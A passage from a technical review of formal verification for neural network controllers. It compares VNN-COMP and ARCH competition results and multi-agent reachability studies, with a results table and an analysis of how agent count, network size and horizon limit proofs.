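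A robust network is not necessarily safe. In the ARCH competition, the double pendulum has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller. Two tools proved that the less robust controller meets its specification, while three tools showed that the more robust one violates its own, stricter specification.

### Large networks, evaluated once

Each question in that separate competition, VNN-COMP, is about one evaluation of a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds each, although some had once taken days.

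The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which concern small changes to the input, affecting anywhere from one to all 150,528 values. VGGNet-16 is about 15,000 times as large as the quadrotor's controller, which has roughly 9,300 parameters. No controller in the ARCH competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

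Several things explain the gap. An image query starts from a small, known set and ends once the verifier has shown that the label doesn't change. In a closed loop, the verifier has to bound the numerical action, pass it through the physics and use the result as the next input. If each step made the set just 5% wider than necessary, and the loop didn't shrink the excess, the set would be about 11 times too wide after 50 steps. If the verifier also had to split every set in two at each step, it would have about $10^{15}$ sets after 50 steps.

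Progress on single networks carries over when a proof about one step is enough. One VNN-COMP benchmark, *cersyve*, combines a neural safety certificate, the policy and the physics into one network. The task is to check whether the certificate is valid throughout a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, and half of the certificates were invalid. A valid certificate proves that the system stays safe for unlimited time, but these systems have only two to six state variables.

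The competition's organisers also checked every counterexample and recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### The missing team benchmark

Neither competition includes a closed loop in which two network-controlled agents react to each other. Marzari and colleagues say that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. The 12 ARCH problems nearly fill that gap for single agents, but no similar set exists for teams.

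An obvious first benchmark would give the intruder its own copy of VerticalCAS, as Akintunde and colleagues did in 2020. The verifier would then have to track 81 combinations of previous advisories instead of nine. The VNN-COMP file format can now express the one-step version of such questions, because its 2026 release lets one property refer to several networks or to several evaluations of the same network.

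According to the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), GoTube v2.0, one of the participating tools, can handle any number of neural controllers in one system. It builds a tube around sampled runs and avoids the wrapping effect, but its guarantee is statistical. That year's benchmarks did not include a team of agents on which to test it.

### Larger systems outside the competitions

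The strongest candidate for a larger team result comes from DiffReach, a tool presented in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026). The largest system Shen and Chou tested it on was a coupled swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, which they analysed over 100 steps. The swarm's joint state is nearly three times as large as the nine-vehicle platoon's, and its horizon has 20 times as many steps.

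DiffReach encloses the state in a restricted Taylor model,

$$c+Az+B\,\tau z+I,$$

where $z$ contains the initial state and time, $\tau$ is the time within the current step and $I$ is an interval for the remaining error. The matrix $A$ preserves the linear relations between agents. The term with $B$ allows some curvature, but only through products with time. For 72 state variables, the two matrices have about 10,500 entries. A full quadratic model would need about 194,000 coefficients for its quadratic terms alone. The fixed size suits graphics processors, and CROWN supplies the bounds for any neural component. The figure of 72 measures the physics, however, and doesn't show how large a policy the method could handle for each drone.

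Other high-dimensional results avoid the hardest part of the team problem. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* includes a 40-dimensional system in which one "publisher" influences 39 "subscribers". The learned value function took about three hours to train. But the subscribers don't influence one another or the publisher, so splitting the system into small parts gives the exact answer.

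*Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) handles 20 agents that each move along a line under random noise. It computes each agent's controller on a separate grid of 100 cells, whereas a joint grid would have $10^{40}$ cells. The method gives a lower bound on the probability that all 20 agents stay within their limits. This bound weakens quickly as the team grows, because each agent's grid model may fail to match the real agent with a probability of up to 7.2% per step. If these failures are independent, the guaranteed probability that all 20 models match their agents for one step is only 23%.

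### The main results side by side

| Result | Agents | Dynamics | Policy | Steps | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, in Sasaki and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | nonlinear, 12 variables | 192 units | 50 | proved | 33 s |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | nonlinear, 3 variables | 256 units | 2.5 s | sound apart from grid error | 27 s |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2025, Cart Pole | 1 | piecewise linear | 32 recurrent units | unlimited | proved | 5–12 s |
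| Akintunde and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | vertical motion | 9 networks of 315 units | 3 | exact answer | up to 17 min |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2025, Simple Spread | 4 | piecewise linear | 16 recurrent units | formula bounds up to 9 | exact answer, not about collisions | – |
| Gates and colleagues, 2023 | 9 | linear, 3 variables each | 30 units | 5 | proved enclosure | 21 s for five agents |
| Dong and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | linear | 40 units | 1, backward | sound, but safety not proved | 322 s per pair |
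| *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis*, 2023 | 50, one neural | nonlinear, 4 variables each | 200 units | 120 | proved enclosure | 2.4 s |
| *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, 2024 | any number from 3 | finitely many states | 8 units | 5 | proved that two can survive | – |
| Shen and Chou, 2026 | 6 | 72 variables | – | 100 | sound enclosure | – |
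| Brorholt and colleagues, 2024 | 9 | discrete model | any, with shield | unlimited | proved within the model | 6.5 s |
| *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding*, 2026 | 2–3 | small discrete models | any, with shield | unlimited | proved within the model | – |
| *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, 2025 | 20 | noisy, 1 variable each | grid controller | fixed horizon | lower bound on probability | – |
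| Cherenson and Panagou, 2026 | 6 | drones carrying a load | not neural | whole mission | 90% coverage, 95% confidence | 2,500 missions |
| Marzari and Marchesini, 2026 | 2 | grid | 32 memory values in total | 1 | estimate, 99% confidence | 48 ms |
| Farooq and Iqbal, 2026 | 7 | grid | decision trees | 200 | estimated probability | 3 h 46 min |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 1,024 | simple vehicle models | graph network | whole runs | observed | 3 h of training |
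| Phillips and colleagues, 2026 | 8 | real quadrotors | not neural | 4 s ahead | observed | 16 ms per set |

Ranking these rows by number of agents would be misleading. The row with 1,024 agents contains no proof, the one with 50 has a single neural policy, and the nine-vehicle platoon's horizon is too short for a change at the front to reach the rear. The starting sets also differ widely, from a four-foot range of heights in the test by Akintunde and colleagues to a whole square in Simple Spread.

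The times also measure different things. Some are for a complete proof, some for one pair or one agent, and one is for training. The ARCH results were measured on the same hardware, but most of the others weren't. A step can last 0.02 seconds in a pole-balancing problem or one second in a flight problem.

### Agents, network or horizon?

Comparisons within one study are more informative than comparisons across studies because fewer things differ between runs. On the platoon, adding vehicles slowed the joint analysis far more than the separate one. The number of agents is therefore a hard limit mainly when the proof must track how all the agents relate to one another. Such a proof can handle more agents when only a few others influence each one, and only in one direction, which is why so many of the large examples are platoons.

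Network size only partly explains how hard a problem is to verify. In the ARCH competition, a car with four state variables and a network of 500 units must reach a small target after 50 steps. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does, in 7 to 11 seconds. The spacecraft docking problem also has four state variables, with 512 units and only 40 steps, but remains unsolved. The car starts from a tiny set of states, while the spacecraft's starting position can vary by 36 metres in each direction. A large network makes verification harder when the set of inputs is wide, because more of its units are then far from linear.

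Longer horizons make exact encodings too slow, as on Lunar Lander. Enclosures usually still finish, but they become too loose unless a stabilising controller keeps them small, as in some of Xie and Alanwar's TORA runs. Invariants and certificates do not depend on the horizon, but they require a verifier to check a much larger region of states.

These limits also compound as agents are added. If two of the competition's quadrotors had to avoid each other, and CROWN-Reach had to split each one's starting set as finely as before, there would be about a million pieces instead of 1,024. Even if each piece took no longer to check, despite having 24 state variables instead of 12, the proof would take 41 days instead of an hour.
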